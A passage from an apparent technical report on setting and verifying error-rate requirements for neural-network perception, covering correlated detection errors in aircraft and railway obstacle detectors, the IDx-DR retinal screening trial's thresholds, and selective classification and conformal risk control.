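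Such complete dependence is unlikely. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) describes CNNs that lose an object for a few video frames but detect it in all the others. These detectors match objects to a set of preset boxes, and an object's score can drop when a neighbouring box becomes the best fit. The researchers found these misses in a few percent of about 8,000 frames. A rule that needs only six detections out of 12 copes well with them. But other misses last longer, and *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume independence over time when a complex detector produces results frequently.

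Even a small amount of dependence between errors is enough to push the miss rate above the limit. If the 12 images succeed or fail together in only one approach out of 500, and errors are independent in all the others, the system misses about 2.5 × 10^-4 of signs.

Lasting differences between approaches have a similar effect. Low sun, fog and fading of the sign last much longer than 1.2 seconds, so they can affect every image of the same approach. Suppose the network misses 5% of images in nine approaches out of ten, but low sun raises this to 55% in the tenth. The average is still 10%. Even if errors are independent within each approach, the system misses 53% of the signs in low sun, or about one sign in 19 overall.

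Pai also assumes that the miss rate is the same for all 12 images, which is less of a problem. The later images are probably easier, because the sign would look nearly 30% wider after the aircraft had moved 19 metres closer. But if errors were independent, unequal miss rates with the same average would make seven misses slightly less likely.

### Specifying a network and verifying it

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula is only for specifying the requirements, and that testers must use realistic, correlated data to verify that the network meets them. The requirements include the original limit of 2 × 10^-4 missed signs per taxi operation. If testers check this limit on complete approaches, a network whose misses cluster will fail, however low its miss rate per image.

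The derivation is therefore still useful as a design method. Developers need a target error rate when they choose a camera and collect training images, before they have a network whose error clustering they can measure. A miss rate of 10% is a reasonable starting point if they are prepared to lower it when they see real image sequences.

However, the reply does not support Pai's stronger claim that the requirements meet the system target "by construction". Pai argues that a network with random errors falls between one that is always right and one that always fails, so limits derived from random errors describe the worst tolerable case. But independent errors are not the worst case for a given miss rate. If all 12 images succeed or fail together, the same 10% miss rate leads to 2,000 times as many missed signs. The figure per image alone therefore does not guarantee that the system meets its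 target, and only the test on complete approaches can show whether it does.

A limit per image that guarantees the target for any pattern of errors is very strict. A million approaches produce 12 million images, and the target allows 200 missed signs. Each missed sign involves at least seven missed images, so a network that misses no more than 1,400 images cannot miss more than 200 signs. That is a miss rate of about 0.012%, roughly 1,000 times lower than Pai's 12.4%. Geng and colleagues describe a similar problem with statistical bounds on errors over time. Engineers can set a bound for each moment and combine the bounds without assuming independence, but the result becomes too cautious to be practical as the sequence grows. Newer methods therefore set bounds for whole trajectories.

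A miss rate of 10% isn't strictly necessary either. A network that always missed the first six images of a sign and detected it in the next six would have a miss rate of 50%, but the system would confirm every sign.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a method for explicitly connecting single errors to dangerous sequences in automated driving. Engineers first describe which patterns of errors are hazardous, then write a formula that limits the probability of the hazard in terms of the probabilities of these patterns. The formula can differ from one condition to another. For example, if a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, it may also misjudge the vehicle's speed and make a dangerous left turn. Rain can cause a sequence of such errors, so a formula that works in dry weather may not work in rain. Pai's binomial formula could serve in conditions where tests show that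 misses are nearly independent.

The order of errors can matter too. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches another that has stopped ahead. The moving car's tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the network missed the stopped car in 10% of images, independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row starting at a given image would be 10^-14. That figure is unreliable, because whatever hides a car in one image may well hide it in the next 13.

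The assumption of independence matters more as the target becomes stricter. If a missed runway sign were classed as hazardous instead of minor, the limit would be 10,000 times lower, but by the binomial formula the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to about 3%. Nearly all of the calculated safety would come from treating 12 similar images as 12 independent chances, and a developer who overlooked this could easily conclude that a modest improvement in the network was enough.

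### Errors outside the calculation

Pai considers only taxi operations in which a No Entry sign is present, which leaves out false alarms. The corresponding branch of the fault tree covers both missed signs and false alarms, but Pai assigns its whole limit of 2 × 10^-4 to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic, and suggests extending the formula to more than two outcomes per image. If the limit were split equally between the two kinds of error, missed signs would be allowed 10^-4, which a miss rate of 10% would still meet if errors were independent.

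False alarms are also the reason not to confirm a sign after a single detection. If one detection in 12 images were enough and errors were independent, a network with a miss rate of 10% per image would miss only one sign in a trillion. But if it also falsely reported a sign in 1% of images, about 11% of sets of 12 images without a sign would trigger an alert.

The derivation does not yet cover robustness. Pai proposes to split the permitted miss rate at a later stage into one part for disturbed or abnormal images and another for ordinary images new to the network. For example, if dirt on the lens caused misses on 4% of images, only 8.4% would remain for everything else. Splitting the rate is better than testing robustness separately, because the crew loses the warning whatever the cause of the miss.

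Conditions can also change after the tests. The formula assumes a constant miss rate, but Pai recognizes that the rate may drift if the camera starts to deliver different kinds of images. Developers therefore have to describe the intended conditions carefully and consider how long they will last. If the miss rate per image doubled from 10% to 20% at an airport with unfamiliar lighting, the number of missed signs would rise nearly eightyfold, even if the errors were independent.

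In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to account for such changes. They build a model of a vision system's errors from data and use it to calculate a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the model still applies there. The final guarantee includes both probabilities, so it becomes weaker when the new environment differs from the old one. They tested the method on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, both much simpler than an airport.

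## Combining several detectors to meet a strict target

A missed No Entry sign counts as a minor failure, so Pai's aircraft can rely on a single CNN. Detecting a car on a level crossing from a driverless train requires a much stricter target, and no single camera detector comes close to meeting it. Engineers often deal with weak components through redundancy, installing several that do the same job so that the system fails only if all of them fail at once. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this idea to freight trains with no staff on board and conclude that a camera-only system could already meet its target.

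### Six channels on one train

Gleirscher and colleagues assess only trains travelling at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open lines, because they found no reliable failure rates for camera detectors on faster trains. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They adopt 10^-7 per hour as the tolerable hazard rate, the highest accepted frequency of this dangerous failure, which is the upper limit for SIL 3, the second-strictest safety integrity level.

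Gleirscher and colleagues choose SIL 3 rather than SIL 4 because a collision between a freight train and an obstacle endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. They take this argument from an earlier risk analysis, and add that the ATO-RISK research project also treats SIL 3 as the strictest level needed. The railway standards did not yet give a value for driverless trains, so their choice is a prediction that the official limit will be no stricter. The argument is convincing for people on the train but weaker for people outside it, since a bus on a level crossing holds just as many passengers whichever kind of train hits it.

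Each detection module has two channels. One uses a CNN, and the other uses conventional image processing without machine learning. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies, and they do not communicate with each other. A program called a voter compares their results. It reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and if the channels give different distances, it reports the shorter one. It also signals a fault if the channels disagree for long.

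The train has three of these modules, and another voter applies the brakes unless all three agree. If the voters work, the system misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it. This design also raises the risk of false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train.

### The calculation

Gleirscher and colleagues assume in their main example that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They judge from published results that neither kind of channel can yet get below 2%. They also assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours. If all failures are independent, the calculation is:

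- both channels of a module miss: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- all three modules miss: 0.0016^3 ≈ 4.1 × 10^-9
- hazard rate: 4.1 × 10^-9 × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour.

This is about 290 times lower than the target and below even the SIL 4 band. The researchers also built a probabilistic model of the module that included faults in sensors, communication links and voters. They found that sensor and voter faults had no significant effect, so the result depends almost entirely on how often the channels misread images.

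The paper gives the hazard rate of a single module as about 6 × 10^-5 per hour, but this intermediate figure is wrong, since 0.0016 × 2/24 is about 1.3 × 10^-4. A page later the paper gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^-4, which fits the corrected figure. The error does not affect the final result, and a single module is far from the target with either figure.

The 4% has to be a miss rate per obstacle, not per image, because the calculation multiplies it by a number of obstacles. By the same calculation, six channels that each miss 10% of obstacles would also satisfy SIL 3, since 0.1^6 × 2/24 is about 8 × 10^-8 per hour. One such detector would be unacceptable on its own. As with Pai's 12 images, nearly all of the calculated safety comes from assuming that errors are independent.

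The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certification under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that lets developers include errors from imperfect machine learning in the failure model. Even under UL 4600, the errors of different detectors may not be independent.

### When the modules fail together

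The following calculation does not come from the paper. It uses a simple common-cause model, in which a fraction β of each module's failures affects all three modules at once and the remaining failures are independent:

hazard rate ≈ 2/24 × [β × 0.0016 + ((1 − β) × 0.0016)^3].

| Shared fraction β | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^-10 | 1/290 |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10^-7 | at the limit |
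| 1% | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 13 times |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 133 times |

If the modules share 1% of their failures, the system misses its target and falls into the band for SIL 1. To meet the target, they can share no more than about one failure in 1,300. A fourth module would hardly help, because it would reduce only the independent part of the hazard rate. The assumed frequency of obstacles matters more. With 1% of failures shared, the system would meet its target if the train encountered an obstacle once a month instead of twice a day.

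No voting rule can recover an obstacle that every detector has missed. Nagao and Machida (2026) describe this limit for any group of object detectors in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. In their example, two detectors examine an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The combined system can get one or two of the three objects right, depending on the voting rule, but no rule lets it detect the dog.

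Detectors with no parts in common can still fail together, because some obstacles are harder to detect than others. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge the risk of a collision, notes that automatic obstacle detection has trouble with bad weather, small objects and unfamiliar kinds of object. All the cameras on a train face these difficulties at the same time.

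Suppose 5% of obstacles are hard, and each channel misses half of these and about 1.6% of the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall. Even if the six channels fail independently on any given obstacle, all six miss one hard obstacle in 64. The hazard rate is then about 6.5 × 10^-5 per hour, or 650 times the target.

Gleirscher and colleagues recognize that fog, snow and sandstorms can spoil the images in both channels. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images are blank or full of noise, so that the voter can stop the train. This safeguard is sensible for thick fog, but it would not help with a dark object at dusk in an image that otherwise looks normal.

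### A test on pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels of a module are independent. For each test image, an algorithm marks on a grid the pixels that were essential to each channel's result. Testers then apply a chi-squared test, which compares how often combinations of results occur with how often they would occur if the channels were unrelated. If they detect dependence, developers retrain the CNN on different data or change its structure. Otherwise, the researchers conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply the miss rates.

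This conclusion does not follow, because the pixels a channel relies on do not determine whether it misses the obstacle. If they did, the conclusion would hold, since quantities calculated separately from two independent grids are also independent. But one channel might rely on varying parts of an obstacle's outline and the other on varying patches of its surface, with no relation between the two, and both could still fail whenever the obstacle is nearly the same grey as the track bed.

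The test can also reject channels whose errors are independent. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. If the obstacle is on the left of the image, both grids will have marks on the left, and the test will tend to find dependence even if the channels' misses are unrelated.

In practice, testers also could not count how often each combination occurs, because even a grid of ten by ten pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible patterns. They would have to simplify the grids first, and the paper does not explain how.

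Applying the chi-squared test to the misses themselves would be more direct. If each channel missed 400 of 10,000 obstacles, independence would predict about 16 joint misses, so 60 joint misses would be strong evidence of a shared cause. But this test could not confirm a shared fraction as low as 0.075% between modules, because that corresponds to one shared miss in about 830,000 obstacles.

The proposed test also compares only the two channels within a module. Gleirscher and colleagues treat the three modules as independent because each is trained differently and uses different image recognition software.

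### Evidence on shared errors

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written software fails independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, far more than independence would predict. Programmers working separately can evidently make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

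CNNs may have even more in common, since developers often train them on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether 16 CNNs made errors on the same images. Two accurate networks will agree on many images by chance, so the researchers corrected for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

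Agreement here means both networks are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

In a test with 160 photographs reduced to edge drawings, the highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. These networks have 121 and 18 layers, respectively, and their layers are connected differently. Given their accuracies of 24% and 20%, chance would make them both right or both wrong on about 105 images. A kappa of 0.793 means that they were both right or both wrong on about 149.

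The value of 0.793 is weak evidence about railway detectors. The edge drawings were very unlike the training images, and the networks got most of them wrong, so we cannot assume that the value holds for channels that miss 4% of obstacles. It also comes from a small set of images. A later paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), examines the statistical uncertainty in such comparisons.

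Geirhos and colleagues also compared CNNs with people. On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. Human lookouts, such as the pilots in Pai's example, may therefore complement a CNN better than a second CNN would.

Shared errors also occur on much easier images. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two CNNs that stored their weights with different precision were wrong on 0.42% and 0.39% of the images. A voter that accepted a digit only if both networks chose it still accepted a wrong digit on 24 images (0.24%). If the errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on less than one image (about 0.0016%). Pairing a CNN with a simpler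 network that has no filters still led the voter to accept wrong digits on 0.17% to 0.25% of images, depending on the versions used.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, varied how they built and trained pairs of small CNNs to try to make the two networks more independent. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for small photographs. Changing the number of layers or the starting weights made almost no difference. Using separate training images reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Chi-squared tests on the errors rejected independence in every case.

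*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports strongly correlated errors between two neural networks on the same collection of small photographs. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The average correlation between their errors was 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. By the paper's estimate, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

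Better models may share more of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. The rate was higher for more accurate models. Language models are very different from obstacle detectors, but if the same pattern holds for detectors, improving every channel would reduce the number of misses while increasing the fraction that the channels share.

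None of these experiments pairs a CNN with conventional image processing on a railway, so the correlation in the freight train design remains unknown. A CNN may well differ more from a conventional program than from another CNN. But the results make independence a poor default assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues even allow developers to use two differently trained networks instead of a CNN and a conventional program.

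### Making the channels different

Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effect of correlation on two channels. For channels with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, the exact form is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and their errors have a correlation of 0.58, both channels miss the same 2.4% of obstacles, 15 times as many as with independent errors. If the three modules were still independent of one another, the hazard rate for the freight train would be about 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour, 11 times the target.

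By the same calculation, the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.23 within each module if the modules were independent of one another. Failures shared by all three modules are much more damaging, since the limit for those is 0.075%. It would therefore make sense to vary the design more between modules than within them, for example by giving each module a different kind of sensor instead of repeating the same pair of camera channels three times.

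Training can also make networks differ, but this can make them less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two CNNs with a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes. A mild penalty raised the pair's combined accuracy on handwritten letters by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

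Giving the CNNs different inputs worked better. In one experiment, five CNNs each received a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five CNNs that received identical images of letters. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For the letters, all five were wrong on about 4%, nearly 7,000 times the expected rate. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

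Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not directly apply to cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Still, adding physically different sensors is more likely to achieve independence than adding CNNs that use similar cameras. Radar does not need daylight, so it might detect an object that every camera misses at dusk. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar and lidar to further improve a design they already consider acceptable. It would be safer to include both from the start, because that design can tolerate so few shared failures.

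Developers would still have to show that the sensors fail independently enough. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two fully independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to get the full benefit takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

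Developers who cannot collect that much data have to allow for shared failures in the design. If they could show only that the three modules on the freight train share at most 10% of their failures, each module would have to miss no more than about one obstacle in 83,000, rather than the one in 625 assumed in the present design.

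## Choosing between missed cases and false alarms

Gleirscher's freight train brakes if any one of its six channels reports an obstacle, so it misses fewer obstacles but has more false alarms. Developers can make the same trade-off with a single network. A CNN used to detect a disease computes a score for each image, and the program flags the case if the score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the people who have the disease but also flags more of those who don't. The same trained network can therefore have many different pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and someone has to choose among them.

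### The cost rule

The choice is simplest when the score is a calibrated probability, which means that of all the patients given a probability of 10%, one in ten has the disease. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision. For a patient with probability p of disease, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and clearing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

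p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the cut-off is a 50% probability of disease. If a missed case is 20 times as harmful, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the program should flag even a patient who is 95% likely to be healthy.

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The network gives 50 patients a 90% probability of having it, 75 patients 40%, 150 patients 10%, 500 patients 2%, and the remaining 225 patients 0%. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss counts as 20.

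| Cut-off | Missed | Healthy but flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 5 | 45% | 99.4% | 1,105 |
| 20% | 25 | 50 | 75% | 94.4% | 550 |
| 4.8% | 10 | 185 | 90% | 79.4% | 385 |
| 1% | 0 | 675 | 100% | 25% | 675 |

The cost ratio does not need to be exact. In this example, any ratio between 9 and 49 leads to the same decisions, because no patient has a probability between 2% and 10%.

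Calibration is the assumption more likely to fail. Softmax values often aren't calibrated, and even a calibrated network loses its calibration when the disease becomes rarer or more common. Suppose a patient's images imply a 4.8% probability of disease in a clinic where 10% of patients have it. In a clinic where only 2% have it, the same images would imply a probability of about 0.9%, well below the cut-off.

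People may also be unable to agree on the costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) notes that meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications, such as an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An alternative is to set a minimum sensitivity and specificity, as the developers of a retinal screening system did before its decisive trial.

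### The minimums for IDx-DR

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it as the first device in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Several CNNs detect signs such as bleeding, and another algorithm combines their results. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the system either refers the patient to an eye care professional or recommends another screening in 12 months.

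*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) sets minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and explains them only as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". The FDA's summary of its decision, available online in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives nearly the same explanation. Neither derives the figures from the harm that a missed case or a false alarm would do. The number of patients recruited affects how precisely a trial can measure sensitivity, but not how many missed cases are acceptable.

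*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, says that the developers had no earlier approval to use as guidance. Three earlier studies had found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly, so the 85% minimum is demanding by comparison. But Abràmoff and colleagues cite these studies when discussing their results and do not present them as the basis for the minimum.

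Other developers soon treated the figures as a rule. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of a different system, calls 85% and 82.5% FDA-mandated cut-offs and bases its sample size on them.

### The trial and its results

Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. Partway through, they began seeking out patients with high blood sugar to include enough people with undiagnosed retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the system and its cut-off beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

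Professional photographers then took a second set of images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and included a scan of its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's output. A patient counted as diseased if either eye had swelling near the centre of the retina or more than mild retinopathy.

For 819 patients there was both a grade and a result from the system. It detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The observed sensitivity was therefore 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%. The main statistical analysis, which corrected the specificity for the extra high-risk patients, gave:

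- sensitivity 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%)
- specificity 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

The trial counted as a success even though the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, because its formal test was against lower values of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The researchers assumed 85% and 82.5% when calculating how many patients they needed. With 198 diseased patients, an observed sensitivity of about 82% would have been enough to rule out 75%, but ruling out everything below 85% would have required about 90%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the sensitivity is above 75%, while 87% is only the best estimate.

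Patients without a complete record could also have changed the result. Forty had no grade from the reading centre, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. (The FDA summary counts 35 such patients and describes the assumption differently, but it gives the same percentage.)

The system was better at detecting the most serious cases. It flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also used the thickness scans to identify sight-threatening disease, the system flagged 47 of the 51 patients who had it.

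### What the minimums mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease:

| | At the minimums | At the trial's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients missed | 15 | 13 |
| Diseased patients referred | 85 | 87 |
| Healthy patients referred | 158 | 84 |
| Share of referred patients who have the disease | 35% | 51% |

In the trial, 73% of referred patients had the disease. The share was that high mainly because nearly a quarter of all patients in the trial had it. A clinic where the disease is less common can expect a larger share of its referrals to be unnecessary.

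Fixed minimums can also rule out the better cut-off. At a cut-off of 4.8%, the invented network above misses 10 patients and wrongly flags 185 healthy people, so it fails the specificity minimum. Compared with a system that exactly meets both minimums, it misses five fewer patients and flags about 27 more healthy people. It is therefore the better choice if a miss does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

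The FDA weighed the two errors only qualitatively. It regarded missed cases as the main risk because they delay treatment. But it noted that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, that later screenings give further chances to find it, and that patients should see an eye specialist regularly anyway. A false alarm leads to an examination that the standard of care already recommends once a year. The FDA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. The application contained no specific information on how patients weighed them.

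The argument about false alarms is convincing as long as there are enough specialists to see the patients. The argument about later screenings is weaker. If misses were independent from one year to the next, the system would miss only about 1.6% of diseased patients twice in a row. But damage outside the photographed area will still be outside it next year. In a separate study in the FDA file, staff photographed 24 patients ten times each, and the system's results were consistent for 23 of them. This consistency is reassuring, but it also means that repeating the test soon afterwards would rarely correct a miss. A test a year later helps mainly because the disease may have advanced, and only if the patient comes back. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule for eye exams.

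### Evidence from later use

The system, now called LumineticsCore, is one of three with FDA clearance for this disease, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

Outside the trial, the system can fail to give a result for many patients. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, without using eye drops to widen the pupils or retaking images that the system rejected. They got a result for 63.4% of patients, compared with 96.1% in the pivotal trial. Staff in the pivotal trial could use drops and retake images, and only 64.7% of patients there had usable images at the first attempt, so much of the difference may come from the German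 procedure.

Among patients with a result, the German study found a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5% for severe retinopathy. The system rated the disease as worse than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of patients and as milder in 4.8%. It reported at least mild disease in 30.5% of patients in whom the ophthalmologist found none. This figure is not directly comparable with the trial's specificity, because the trial counted mild retinopathy as negative.

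A system's measured sensitivity depends heavily on the standard it is compared with. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, cites a Dutch study of IDx-DR that found sensitivity of 79% to 91% and specificity of 85% to 94%, depending on how the researchers graded the disease. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* combined ten studies of various systems, with 45,785 participants, and found a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 92.0%, but the comparison was with human graders.

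Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a successor to IDx-DR that works with a cheaper handheld camera. Using the same photographs in both comparisons, the network detected 97.3% of the eyes that experts judged diseased from those photographs, but only 79.6% of the eyes judged diseased by experts who had larger, better images and a thickness scan. A minimum sensitivity therefore means little without a specified method for establishing who has the disease.

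Per patient, the handheld system had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2%, both below the 2018 minimums. It still met its own targets, which only required that it not be unacceptably worse than a set standard. Abràmoff and colleagues defend the lower sensitivity on the grounds that many clinics cannot afford the original camera. Since 87.2 ÷ 81.5 is about 1.07, the handheld system would find more diseased patients if it screened at least 7% more people. This is a good argument for clinics that would otherwise not screen at all, but a clinic that already has the better camera would miss more cases if it switched.

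### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A developer can reduce both kinds of error by letting the network abstain when its confidence is low and leaving those cases to a person. Two figures then describe the network's performance: coverage, the share of cases it decides, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a method for choosing the confidence cut-off. The user specifies an accepted error rate r and a small probability δ that the guarantee will fail, and supplies labelled images that played no part in training. The measure of confidence can be the highest softmax value, which need not be calibrated because the method uses it only to rank the images. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

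1. It sorts the images by confidence and tries a cut-off in the middle.
2. It counts the images above the cut-off, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. It computes an upper confidence bound b on the true error rate by solving Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k, summed over j = 0, 1, …, e. If the true error rate were b, the network would make so few errors only with probability δ/k.
4. If b is below r, it tries a lower cut-off so that the network can decide more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

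Each step halves the remaining range, so the number of steps, k, is about 15 for 25,000 images. Dividing δ by k keeps the total probability of failure below δ even though the algorithm tries several cut-offs.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five highest scores. With an accepted error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001, ResNet-50 could decide 59% of the photographs, and an older CNN called VGG-16 could decide 54%. On 25,000 separate test photographs, ResNet-50 was wrong on 1.89% of those it decided. When only the highest-scoring category counted, it could decide 26% at the same accepted error rate. These results are from 2017, and more accurate networks should be able to decide a larger share.

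The published figures do not quite support the stated confidence of 99.9%. When the algorithm chose the cut-off, ResNet-50 decided about 14,800 photographs and was wrong on 1.81% of them. By the formula in step 3, a true error rate of 2% would produce this few errors about one time in 20, so the confidence is about 95%. A confidence of 99.9% would have required a measured error rate of about 1.6%, and the coverage would probably have been nearer 55%. The method is still sound, and the error rate on the separate photographs is still below 2%.

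Abstention can leave people with much more work. IDx-DR abstains when the images are poor, and its instructions require staff to test such patients again or refer them. At the German hospital's rate, 366 of every 1,000 patients would need another test or a specialist. The patients whose images the system rejected had a mean age of 61, compared with 46 for those with a result, and many of the difficult cases had cataracts or small pupils. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a later version gave a result for fewer patients in the trial data (95.18% instead of 96.35%), but its sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and its specificity also rose slightly.

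Abstention is useful in a car only if the car has a safe response of its own, such as slowing down. When the network is uncertain about a pedestrian, the car has perhaps a second to react, whereas a clinic can refer a patient the following week.

The method also limits only the combined rate of misses and false alarms, so if a disease is rare enough, a network can stay within the limit and still miss every case. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave controlling the two kinds of error separately to future work.

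### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control can set a limit on misses alone. It requires a set of labelled calibration images and a measure of loss that can only stay the same or fall as the cut-off is lowered. For a pedestrian detector, the loss on an image can be the share of its pedestrians that the detector misses, from 0 to 1. If L_i(t) is the loss on image i at cut-off t, the developer chooses the highest cut-off for which

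(L_1(t) + L_2(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the accepted average loss, and the added 1 represents the worst possible loss on the next image. With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, the losses may add up to at most 49, so the detector may miss an average of 4.9% of the pedestrians in each image. With 99 images, the permitted average is about 4.0%. With fewer than 19 images, no cut-off can provide the guarantee, because the added 1 alone exceeds the limit.

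The expected loss on the next image is guaranteed to be at most α, provided that the calibration images and the next image are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If the cut-off were chosen with the next image's true loss included, the average loss over all n + 1 images would be at most α. The next image is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most α. The actual procedure uses the worst possible loss for the next image instead, which makes the cut-off the same or lower, so the loss can't be greater.

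The method requires no assumption about how the network works or how accurate it is. But it doesn't limit false alarms, so with a poor network the cut-off may have to be so low that the program flags almost everyone.

This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Suppose a developer calibrates a retinal system on 199 diseased patients and accepts a miss rate of 5%. The rule permits nine misses. If the patients are an independent random sample, the true miss rate will still exceed 5% in nearly half of such calibrations, and 7% in about one in ten. A developer who needs confidence in a particular cut-off should choose it using an upper confidence bound on the miss rate.

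Conformal prediction, a closely related method, bounds a single quantity, such as the distance between a network's position estimate and the true position. The developer sorts N calibration errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at place (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. If a new error is exchangeable with the calibration errors, it will be no larger than the bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

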